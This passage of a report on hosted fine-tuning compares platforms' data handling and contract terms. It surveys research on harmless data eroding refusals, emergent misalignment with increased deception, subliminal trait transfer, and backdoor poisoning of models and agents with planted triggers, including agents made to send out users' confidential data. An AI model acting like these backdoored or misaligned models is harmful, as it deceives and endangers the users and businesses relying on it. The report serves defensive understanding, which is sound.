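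Azure customers have made similar complaints. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) described an organisation with permission to change Azure's content filters on a deployed model. It wanted to train a classifier, but 70 examples failed the training check for violence. The classifier needed those examples to learn to recognise violent text, so Azure had probably identified their content correctly and still blocked a legitimate use. Microsoft also says that customers can't change the training check's thresholds and that their filter settings don't affect it. A second user, in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, complained that Azure didn't identify the rows at fault. The message Ayala quoted did give a count and a heading for line numbers, so Microsoft may have explained some rejections better than others.

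These posts are anecdotes and can't establish a false-positive rate, the share of harmless examples or models that a check wrongly flags. People whose files pass have no reason to write to a forum, and nobody else can inspect the flagged files to see whether they were as clean as their owners believed. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many jobs OpenAI and Microsoft processed and what was in them.

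When a platform rejects a training file without explanation, the customer doesn't know what to correct and may remove lines until the file passes. This may take out useful examples and leave any harmful ones in place. Unexplained rejections may also teach customers to treat a rejection as an obstacle to get around. The next time the platform rejects a file, the team may assume it's another false alarm, even if somebody has tampered with the data.

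The companies have a reason to withhold some details, because an attacker who learned exactly which lines had triggered the filter could rewrite them and try again. This argument is stronger for withholding thresholds than line numbers, and weakest for withholding details of a test that crashed. Microsoft's privacy design may add to the problem. Azure keeps only the verdict on whether a model can be deployed, so a customer who asks about a rejection later may find little information about it.

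### What happens to the data after upload

The platforms say much more about what they do with a customer's file than about what they look for in it. The next table leaves out Azure and Databricks, whose documents above cover evaluation and formatting. Microsoft promises that it doesn't store training data for its evaluation.

| | How long it keeps the training file | May it train its own models on the data? | Can the customer delete the data? | Outside audits |
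|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the customer deletes it | Only if the customer opts in | Yes, or set an expiry date | Yes, by independent auditors |
| AWS (Bedrock) | File stays in the customer's own storage | Model makers have no access to it | Yes, in the customer's own storage | Claims alignment with HIPAA, SOC and PCI DSS |
| Together AI | No fixed period | Only if the customer opts in | Yes, in the settings | SOC 2 Type 2 |
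| Fireworks (managed training) | Until the customer deletes it | No | Yes, after the job | SOC 2 Type II; ISO 27001, 27701 and 42001 |
| Thinking Machines Lab (Tinker) | As long as the service requires | No | Yes, on written request | No certificate named |

Nearly all platforms promise not to train on customers' data, but the promise may cover only one of a company's products. Thinking Machines Lab's *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026), which cover free access to the company's own models, allow it to keep what customers send indefinitely and use it for training. A support worker who pasted a few tickets into the free service to try it out would have accepted nearly the opposite of Tinker's terms. The worker would probably also have broken the free service's rules, which forbid personal data.

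In Tinker's contract, the company promises not to use customers' content to improve its technology, but the attached data agreement allows it to anonymise personal data and process the anonymised data for its own purposes. Customers would have to ask which clause applies.

Companies with strict privacy rules often look for "zero data retention", under which a provider stores nothing once it has processed a request. This is hard to combine with hosted training, because the platform needs the examples for as long as the job runs. OpenAI excludes fine-tuning from its zero-retention option. Fireworks refuses all training jobs and uploads once an administrator turns the policy on for training. Together AI's setting covers only content sent after the customer enables it, so a team must delete any earlier files itself.

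Customers have to delete more than their training files to remove sensitive data. Together AI lists training files and finished models separately, and a customer needs to delete both to remove a leaked card number. Fireworks keeps intermediate copies of the model and job logs for 30 days unless the customer asks for earlier removal. If the customer deletes only the dataset when the job ends, copies of a model trained on it can remain for up to a month.

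Outside audits are the closest these documents come to independent evidence that a company keeps its promises. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor examines over a period of months whether a company's security controls operate as described. In *Powering Secure AI*, Together AI's head of security, Chamorro, announced that the company had passed such an audit, which covered areas such as access management, encryption and incident response. The company's own announcement is not independent evidence, but it is based on an auditor's report.

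Fireworks says its three ISO certificates cover information security (ISO 27001), privacy (ISO 27701), and responsible development of AI systems, including risk assessment and bias (ISO 42001). AWS claims only "alignment" with standards that include the US health-privacy law HIPAA and the card industry's PCI DSS, and alignment may mean less than certification. Thinking Machines Lab lets a customer carry out an audit once a year, with 30 days' notice and a scope agreed by both sides. A team of five support workers won't carry out such an audit, though a large bank might.

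These audits all cover how the provider handles data, regardless of what the data contains. A platform that passed them all could still encrypt and store the 40 planted lines as required, then train a model on them.

### Duties that stay with the customer

Shared responsibility is the division of security duties between a platform and its customer, set by contract and documentation. In these contracts, the two mostly have separate duties. The platform protects the training file from outsiders, and the customer is responsible for its contents.

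Thinking Machines Lab states most directly that customers are responsible for making sure that their datasets are "appropriate and sufficient" for their purposes, that they have the right to use them and that the use is lawful. The company accepts no responsibility for the creation of fine-tuned models. It lists a moderation service among its subcontractors and reserves the right to monitor what customers upload, but takes on no obligation to do so. Customers who count on that monitoring therefore can't complain if the company doesn't do it.

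Together AI's terms, updated in May 2026, likewise make customers responsible for all inputs and outputs, but guarantee that the service will perform materially as its usage documentation describes. That documentation describes a format check, so a customer might have grounds for complaint if the server accepted a malformed file, but not if it accepted a correctly formatted file containing false information. Neither party owes the other confidentiality unless they agree to it in writing, although the company separately promises to protect content from unauthorised access. Tinker's contract goes further and protects a customer's confidential datasets for five years after the contract ends.

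Together AI forbids customers from sending it any financial or medical information, or sensitive personal data such as birth dates and credit card numbers. Thinking Machines Lab bars health and financial information and anything about children under 13. These rules seriously restrict what an online shop can upload. A support ticket that repeats a card number plainly breaks them, and one about a failed payment might. Neither company describes a check that would find such a ticket, so the team could break its contract on the first upload and see only a message that the file was ready. For these customers, screening data before upload is therefore a contractual duty as well as a sensible precaution.

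If something goes wrong, the customer bears most of the cost. Suppose the team has paid Thinking Machines Lab $600 over the past year, and the planted order code leads the assistant to promise 400 refunds of $50 each, costing the shop $20,000. Even if the shop could show that the company was partly at fault, Tinker's contract limits compensation to the greater of $100 and the past year's fees, so at most $600, with exceptions that include gross negligence and breaches of the law. The limit doesn't apply to the customer's duty to cover claims that arise from its datasets or its fine-tuning. Together AI's general limit is also a year's payments. Larger customers can negotiate separate agreements that override these terms, but a team of five will normally accept the standard ones.

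The model may come from a third company. Customers who use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's cloud must follow Anthropic's usage policy under AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* disclaims responsibility for the cloud platform. Thinking Machines Lab similarly offers open-weight models from other makers and accepts no responsibility for them beyond making them available. If the base model already contained a backdoor, the customer would have to raise it with the model's maker, under whatever licence came with the download.

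Some of this division is reasonable, since only the support workers know the shop's policy and have its help-desk records. But the contracts also assign the customer the risks of safety loss and backdoors in base models, which is harder to justify. Testing for those problems takes skills and tools that a platform is likely to have and a support team isn't, and a platform could test a popular base model once for thousands of customers.

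The practitioners who trusted their suppliers to have handled security were therefore relying on something these contracts don't promise. The terms don't show whether fine-tuning customers read them before accepting them.

### OpenAI's withdrawal and where its customers can go

OpenAI describes the broadest test of finished models, but it is leaving the fine-tuning business. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026, and on 2 July it stopped new jobs for organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI suggests replacing its retired tuned models with newer base models such as GPT-5.4 nano, but its fine-tuning guide lists only the GPT-4.1 family. Customers who switch get a better model but can't train it on their own data, such as old support tickets.

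OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company said fewer customers need fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and prompting them is now cheaper and faster. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer doubted this explanation and speculated that the company was short of computing power. Another worried, with good reason, about having wasted money on a model that would stop working once OpenAI retired its base model.

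Customers who leave could end up with fewer checks, but neither OpenAI nor Sawers gives figures on where they are going. Many may stop fine-tuning. Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that makes tools for monitoring AI systems, told developers that a small group of specialist firms trains more than ever while everyone else has moved to improving prompts, tools and tests. Arize sells to the second group, and so does Tessl, which published Sawers's article, so both have an interest in this account. If it is right, teams without security expertise are the most likely to give up training, which would remove much of the risk. A support assistant that reads the returns policy from a document can still give a wrong answer if the document is out of date, but the team can correct it by editing one page.

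For teams that want to continue training, Sawers names Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock as managed services that remain, and open-weight models as the other option. AWS does not describe content screening or a safety test of the tuned model in its Bedrock guide, and neither do Together AI and Fireworks in their training documents. Databricks is also withdrawing its managed service, with removal set for 14 August 2026. It directed customers to AI Runtime, which supplies computing power for training and is closer to renting machines than to submitting a training file.

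The available choices have thus shifted towards platforms that describe fewer checks. Some customers have probably followed, especially those whose files OpenAI kept rejecting, since they have the strongest reason to want fewer checks. But this is an inference from the platforms available. Confirming it would require counting the customers who moved and finding out what their new platforms actually check, including any screening that the companies don't publish.

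A support team that moved from OpenAI to Together AI would lose little protection against its old returns policy or the planted refunds, because neither company describes a way of catching them. But it would lose OpenAI's enforced test of whether the new model had started to give dangerous advice, and would have to run its own.

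## Experiments in which ordinary data does harm without an attacker

An honest team can damage a model by fine-tuning it on data that contains nothing harmful. The tuned model may refuse fewer dangerous requests, behave badly on subjects its training data never mentioned, pick up hidden traits from examples that another model wrote, or repeat customers' personal details. Controlled experiments can establish that training caused such a change by comparing the same model before and after. Most of these experiments use public datasets and small open-weight models rather than files like the support team's, so they can't show how often the damage happens to paying customers.

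### Harmless examples and weaker refusals

The concern goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained two models that normally refuse harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one epoch on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm.

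After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly raised it less, from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2. The models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2, and these did not prevent the harm. A higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights larger, generally increased the harm, as did processing fewer examples at a time. Adding 500 examples of proper refusals to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 19.7%, still more than three times its rate before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

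Refusing is a learned behaviour, and further training can overwrite it. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models either lost their safety training or became less safe as they became more helpful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises later explanations, in which safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights. If so, a training file in which every answer starts by helping could weaken refusals even if it contained nothing dangerous.

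Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the examples or the training process caused the damage. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones that a small Llama model had written, then trained that model on them. The model lost far less safety than it did when trained on the original answers. The unfamiliar content or format of the answers therefore seems to matter more than training itself.

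Some examples with harmless content also do more damage than others. In *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025), researchers picked out unusual examples from the Dolly dataset, and the harm peaked when they trained on only 50 to 100 of them. A lower learning rate reduced the harm. An honest team would assemble such a set only by chance, which is more likely when the dataset is small.

### Where newer results disagree

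Some later experiments confirmed the finding on narrower tasks. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama-2 and Mistral-7B complied with more harmful requests after training on school mathematics, on judging whether a text is positive or negative, and on code. Fraser and colleagues also found a substantial increase in all four combinations of model and dataset they tested.

In the 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, by contrast, ordinary training did little to weaken refusals. After one epoch on 5,000 Alpaca examples with LoRA, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 95% of 100 harmful requests, up from 82%, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 100% to 99%. But when the researchers deliberately overfitted the same two models on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, refusals on a set of 50 requests fell from 74% to 6% for Llama and from 100% to 22% for Qwen. Qwen, which refused more reliably at the start,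 kept more of its refusals, though two models are too few to establish a rule. A team is unlikely to reproduce that training run by accident, but ten examples is the minimum in OpenAI's guide, and a content screen would flag none of them.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, offer a possible explanation for the mixed results. They found that a cleaned version of Alpaca barely affected three recent models. The damage came from harmless examples that the untuned model tended to refuse, for instance because a question sounded dangerous. Training the model to answer such questions could also teach it to answer dangerous ones. These examples raised the models' average scores to between 1.9 and 2.8, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help with something harmful. An automatic classifier flagged none of the examples.

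The researchers built those examples for the experiment, and the effect was small when the examples made up a tenth of the training set. Most of the increase came after their share passed 70%. An online shop probably has few tickets like these. A pest-control company or a pharmacy might have many, because its customers have good reasons to ask about poisons and overdoses, but Wang and colleagues did not test data from such businesses.

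Studies also disagree about how the number of epochs affects safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally fell during the first two epochs and then recovered. Both models with 8 billion weights ended about as safe as they began, and only the smallest model was less safe on average. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), by contrast, longer training on mathematics and code slowly but steadily increased unsafe answers. A team therefore can't count on either stopping early or training longer to keep a model safe.

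The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer. Each study defined "unsafe" differently, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Study | Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Alpaca (5,000 examples) | 18% | 5% |
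| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Alpaca (5,000 examples) | 0% | 1% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | School mathematics | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen-3-4B | School mathematics | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Newer models may well be more robust, but these studies can't establish that because they also differ in other ways. For example, Qi and colleagues retrained all of Llama-2's weights, while Li and colleagues trained adapters. The results suggest that harmless data can seriously weaken a model's safety, though it often doesn't, and that a team can't tell which will happen by reading its training examples.

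### What a single safety test can miss

The result of safety-testing a finished model depends partly on chance, and Fraser and colleagues measured how much. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after every epoch, and repeated each run with five random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Including the models trained on self-written answers, they produced 150 checkpoints, which they tested with 440 unsafe requests.

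In the most extreme case, the Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending only on the seed. Results also varied when the same model was tested repeatedly, because models normally choose words with some randomness. This variation was generally wider after fine-tuning. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one fine-tuned model scolded the user on one attempt and produced racist abuse on another.

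Compliance rates of 73% and 82% on unsafe requests are both too high for release, so a team would make the same decision with either seed. The variation matters when a score is near the limit the team will accept, or when the team compares two versions and picks the one with the safer score. A small test adds to the uncertainty. If a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of dangerous requests, a test of 20 such requests has about a 36% chance of finding no unsafe answers. With 100 requests, the chance is below 1%.

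An average can also hide a serious failure in one area, a problem that *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes mathematically. Fraser and colleagues used 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. If training made a model comply with all ten requests in a category where it had previously refused them all, and changed nothing else, its overall score would move by only 2.3 percentage points.

The choice of test questions can reverse the conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on school mathematics looked safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another. So when a team reports that its model tested as safe, the result covers only that model and the questions used, often with one attempt at each question.

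Fraser and colleagues got more reassuring results when they tuned GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's own service. The model complied with fewer unsafe requests than before, which they attributed to protections that OpenAI had added. However, the answers it did give could be more toxic, which a test that counts only refusals would miss. One answer included a threat to kill someone for voting.

One training run on Dolly in the experiment cost $37.95, so five runs would have cost about $190, which even a small company could probably afford. During testing, OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because the unsafe test questions included some about politics. A platform could therefore mistake a team's responsible testing of its model for misuse.

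### Narrow flaws that spread

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow, flawed data. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025 by training models on code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the tuned models wrote insecure code as expected but also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the data presented insecure code as teaching material.

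The effect turned out to be less common than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently across random seeds in only two of 12 open-weight models. Larger models were more prone to it. When they repeated the work with medical data, stopping training early prevented the spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. They conclude that good training practice can avoid the problem. But a team would first have to know the problem exists, and the bad behaviour appears in subjects that its own test questions probably don't cover.

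*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) benchmarked eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets. It found no clear link between model size and misalignment, so choosing a small model may not help. It also found that the overall misalignment rate can stay low while particular behaviours change substantially. Deception increased most consistently across the models.

Superficial features of the data, such as answer length, also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length and largely disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths. Repairs that work may still be incomplete. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites experiments in which three common remedies reduced the bad behaviour, but it resurfaced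 in certain contexts, some of them harmless.

The number of bad examples in a dataset is a poor guide to the danger. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of its flawed data made up to 60% of the model's answers misaligned, while training on a different 5% produced 20%.

These experiments mostly used data that researchers had chosen for its flaws, so they are weak evidence about a support team's ticket file in which 3% of the answers quote an old returns policy. That team's most likely problem is still that the model tells customers the wrong number of days for returns. Emergent misalignment is a more realistic worry for a company whose whole archive is bad in a way that could hurt people, such as years of insecure code or unsound medical advice.

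### Training on examples that a model wrote

Many teams ask an AI model to write or polish their examples, as the support team might do with its tickets. The model can introduce errors. A less obvious risk is subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's text picks up a trait that seems unrelated to the text.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats as well, although anyone reading the training data would have seen only numbers.

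Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in one Qwen model. They did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models. Other researchers later reported it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, but most teams use LoRA, so this explanation offers them little reassurance. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains models, so its customers can't tell whether the explanation applies to them.

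Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely when a team uses one company's model to polish replies and trains another company's model on them. The risk is greater when a team builds on its own earlier work. Suppose last year's assistant promised refunds too readily. If the team trains this year's assistant from the same base model on the old one's replies, the habit could carry over even if the team first deletes every reply about refunds. The experiments show that this could happen in principle, but they did not test support conversations.

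Model-written examples can also weaken refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained models on another model's answers to make them harder to manipulate in several languages. The models instead became easier to manipulate, including three with 12 to 14 billion weights, and neither retraining all the weights nor changing the learning rate solved the problem. Fraser and colleagues found little loss of safety when they trained a model on model-written answers, but that model had written the answers itself, so they contained little that was new to it.

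The sensible precaution is to record which model wrote or edited each example. Without that record, a team that later discovers a fault in one of those models can't tell which examples to remove.

### Personal data that surfaces after a deletion

A model can memorise a customer's details from a single example. Retraining without that example removes those details but can expose somebody else's.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, a study led from Northeastern University. They inserted real email addresses from the collapsed energy company Enron into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, on the result. They gave the model 25,000 short snippets of web text to continue and collected every training address in its output. They then removed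 those addresses from the data, retrained from the base model and repeated the test with the same snippets.

After retraining, the model no longer revealed the removed addresses, but it revealed others that the first model had not. The test found no addresses only after four rounds of removal and retraining. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance, the researchers trained five more models without removing anything, and these revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a removal. The newly exposed addresses had probably been close to memorised from the start, since they were about as predictable to the original model as the ones it had revealed.

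Adding personal data also caused problems. A model trained on half the addresses revealed 57 of them, while one trained on the full set revealed 283, about five times as many for twice the data. Addresses already in the smaller set usually became easier to extract when the researchers added others. In a separate experiment, a model revealed some addresses only after it trained on later text with similar names. When the researchers removed the overlapping text and retrained, the model did not reveal 167 of 177 such addresses.

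Suppose a customer asks the support team to delete their record. The team deletes it, retrains the assistant and checks that the customer's address no longer comes up. A different customer's address might now appear, and the team would miss it unless they searched the output for every address in the file. This is another reason to screen out personal details before the first training run.

The exact numbers may not carry over to a current model. The removal experiment used GPT-2-XL, although the researchers also saw email addresses surface later in training in some newer models. They studied only email addresses, not card numbers or postal addresses, and a different set of snippets might have revealed more after the fourth round. These limits create more doubt about how often leaks occur than about whether a team should look for them.

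### Whether lost refusals matter in a narrow job

Many tuned models do one limited task, so harmful answers outside that task may matter little. A returns assistant might explain how to write malware if asked, but customers rarely ask, and someone who wants malware has better places to look.

For some models, this objection is largely right. The law firm's contract sorter only assigns categories to contracts from staff, so it has little chance to give dangerous advice. Some of the safety loss measured in such models also comes from scoring errors. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen models to answer multiple-choice questions, the models often replied to unsafe requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. One model's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. A firm that relied on this figure might reject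 a model that was harmless, though useless for conversation.

The objection is much weaker for an assistant that chats with the public, because training a model on returns doesn't limit what people can type to it. Qi and colleagues give the example of a school that tunes a model to tutor its pupils, trusts the original safety training and doesn't notice that it has weakened. An online shop could face a similar problem if a distressed customer mentions self-harm in a complaint about a late parcel. Such messages may be rare, but one bad answer could do serious harm, and the shop would have to explain it.

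Training can also damage behavior other than refusals. An assistant that misleads customers about refunds or reveals another customer's email address fails at its narrow job, even if it still refuses to discuss malware. A team with a limited task can reasonably spend less time on malware questions, provided it uses some of the time saved to check for deception and leaked data.

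## Experiments with tampered data and tampered models

Researchers have put working backdoors in models by planting from ten to more than a thousand examples in the training data. Others have tampered with the base model, which leaves no sign of the attack in the customer's training file. Because the researchers choose both the hidden behaviour and its trigger, they can measure how often an attack works. But each experiment assumes the attacker has some kind of access, and a high success rate doesn't mean that a real attacker could easily get that access.

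### 250 documents in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned text as models grow. They were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. The hidden behaviour was to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

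The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token and rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably broken text. The attack failed with 100 tampered documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. Those 250 documents supplied about one in 29,000 training tokens for the smallest model and one in 620,000 for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

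This finding mainly concerns companies that make base models. The support team will never pretrain a model, so 250 is not an estimate of how many bad tickets would corrupt its assistant. The team could inherit a backdoor planted during pretraining, but only if it survived the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

The evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is mixed. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and trained it to switch from English to German on cue. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and a short round of fine-tuning on examples of the correct behaviour removed almost all of it. However, they point out that earlier research found more persistent backdoors in larger models.

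### 50 to 90 examples in fine-tuning

In separate experiments from the same study, closer to the support team's situation, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on files in which some examples paired a harmful request and a trigger with a harmful answer. An equal number showed refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and the rest were ordinary instructions. The tuned model complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present and still refused them otherwise. The attack needed about as many planted examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

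The result also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It took between 50 and 90 planted examples to make the model switch from English to German in more than 80% of trials, whether the file contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 0.09% of the largest file. Making GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests took more planted examples than it did for Llama. The researchers couldn't determine why because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains models.

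Tests of general ability did not reveal the poisoning. One Llama model, tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, answered 75% of a set of easy science questions correctly. A model tuned on the same amount of clean data answered only 50% correctly, possibly because its examples were less varied. Both did worse than the original model, which scored 95%, but a team that compared only the two tuned models on this test would have picked the one with the backdoor.

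### Why the count can matter more than the share

Suppose somebody plants 50 tickets that link an unusual order code with refunds. These tickets make up 5% of a file of 1,000 tickets and 0.05% of a file of 100,000. In both cases, the training program processes the code 50 times in each epoch, and each time it adjusts the weights to make a refund more probable after that code. The other tickets don't contain the code, so the loss on them hardly depends on what the model does when the code appears, and training on them does little to correct what the model learns from the planted tickets.

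This explanation is plausible, but Souly and colleagues did not test it directly. They suggest a related explanation, that a model needs a certain number of separate weight adjustments on poisoned data. A training program processes examples in groups called batches and adjusts the weights once per batch. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total.

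The number of planted examples needed also depends on the training settings. In files of 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 90 planted examples at the lowest learning rate tested and 20 at a rate 16 times higher. The size of the file had a much weaker effect. In the formula that best fitted the fine-tuning results, the number needed grew roughly with log log n, where n is the number of examples in the file. The value of log log n hardly changes between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit almost as well.

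The 40 planted refund lines in the support team's file are just below the range of 50 to 90. This is little reassurance, because the experiments used each example only once, while a team that trains for three epochs shows the model each planted line three times.

An attack needs roughly the same number of planted examples even as the dataset grows, so reading a sample becomes less likely to catch them. If a file of 1,000 tickets contains 50 planted ones, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly include at least one. If a file of 100,000 contains the same 50, the chance falls to about 14%.

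The share of poisoned examples in the training data may still matter. Souly and colleagues planted simple behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more poisoned examples. They also spread the poisoned examples randomly through the file. When they put them all first, followed by 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor almost disappeared.

The result also does not carry over to ordinary mistakes. If 300 tickets wrongly state a 30-day return period and 3,000 correctly state 14 days, they give conflicting answers to the same customer question, so the share of wrong answers should matter a great deal. Clean data rarely contradicts a backdoor as long as the trigger is rare there.

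### Ten examples and a hundred alerts

The test with the fewest poisoned examples was run in 2026 by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. Digital Trends reported that she first trained an open-weight model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when a user told it not to, then trained it to write insecure code. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably produced code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

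Ten examples is well below the range in the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the two tests aren't comparable. Digital Trends doesn't give the size of the rest of the training file or the learning rate, and Paxton-Fear controlled the whole training run. Someone with that control can choose settings that make a few examples count for more, but a contractor who slips ten lines into a customer's file can't. Paxton-Fear's test is better evidence of how easily someone could publish a tampered model than of how few bad lines would spoil an honest team's training.

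Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, planted wrong labels instead of hidden code. They imagined a security team that uses a model to sort alerts about suspicious programs into harmless and malicious. They built a synthetic set of 1,000 alerts and added 100 malicious alerts about one user, all labelled harmless. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on the mixture. When tested on 100 other malicious alerts about the same user, both models classified all of them as harmless.

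Models tuned on clean data, the proper comparison, also made mistakes. The clean Llama model dismissed 20% of the alerts about that user, and the clean Qwen model dismissed 71%. The poisoned data therefore caused most of the failure in Llama but less than a third of it in Qwen.

Both poisoned models also did worse overall, with 82.7% accuracy on the validation alerts, compared with 96% and 86% for the clean versions. Karlsen and Eilertsen stress that this is still more than four times the accuracy of the untuned models, so a team that compared the poisoned model only with the untuned version would see a large improvement.

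But 85% of the original alerts were harmless, so a model that dismissed every alert would score about 85% on a test set with the same mix. The poisoned models may have learned to dismiss malicious alerts in general, and Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the models treated malicious alerts about other users. The experiment shows that 100 wrong labels can make a model dismiss malicious alerts about one user, but it doesn't establish that the effect was limited to that user, which an attacker would want in order to avoid notice.

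### Planted examples that expose other people's data

An attacker may plant data to extract information rather than to make the model misbehave. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, an outside contributor who planted 50 samples roughly tripled the extraction of other contributors' data. Planted text is therefore a privacy problem even when it doesn't change how the assistant treats ordinary customers.

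The support team's customers are in a similar position, but they write only the prompts in the training file. They have less control than someone who can submit complete examples, so the tripling may overstate what a customer could achieve through the help desk.

### Agents trained on recorded work

An agent is a model that can use software tools, for instance to look up an order or send a message, as well as write text. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors that made agents send users' confidential information to an attacker's server. They used two benchmarks, τ-Bench, which includes retail tasks that resemble the support team's work, and WebArena, which tests agents that browse websites.

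For the retail tasks, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,000 clean recordings of successful work, plus some planted ones. With 40 planted recordings, the backdoor never worked. With 80, it worked in about 1% of tasks, and with 100, it worked in 97%. For the browsing agent, which had about 45,000 training examples, 225 planted examples were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 brought the backdoor's success rate to 99%. The tampered agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents tuned on clean data.

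These counts are close to those in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, but they don't show whether the number of planted examples or their share of the data matters for agents. The browsing agent needed more planted examples, though they made up a smaller share of its data, and the tasks and hidden actions also differed. A proper test would keep the number of planted recordings fixed while adding clean ones.

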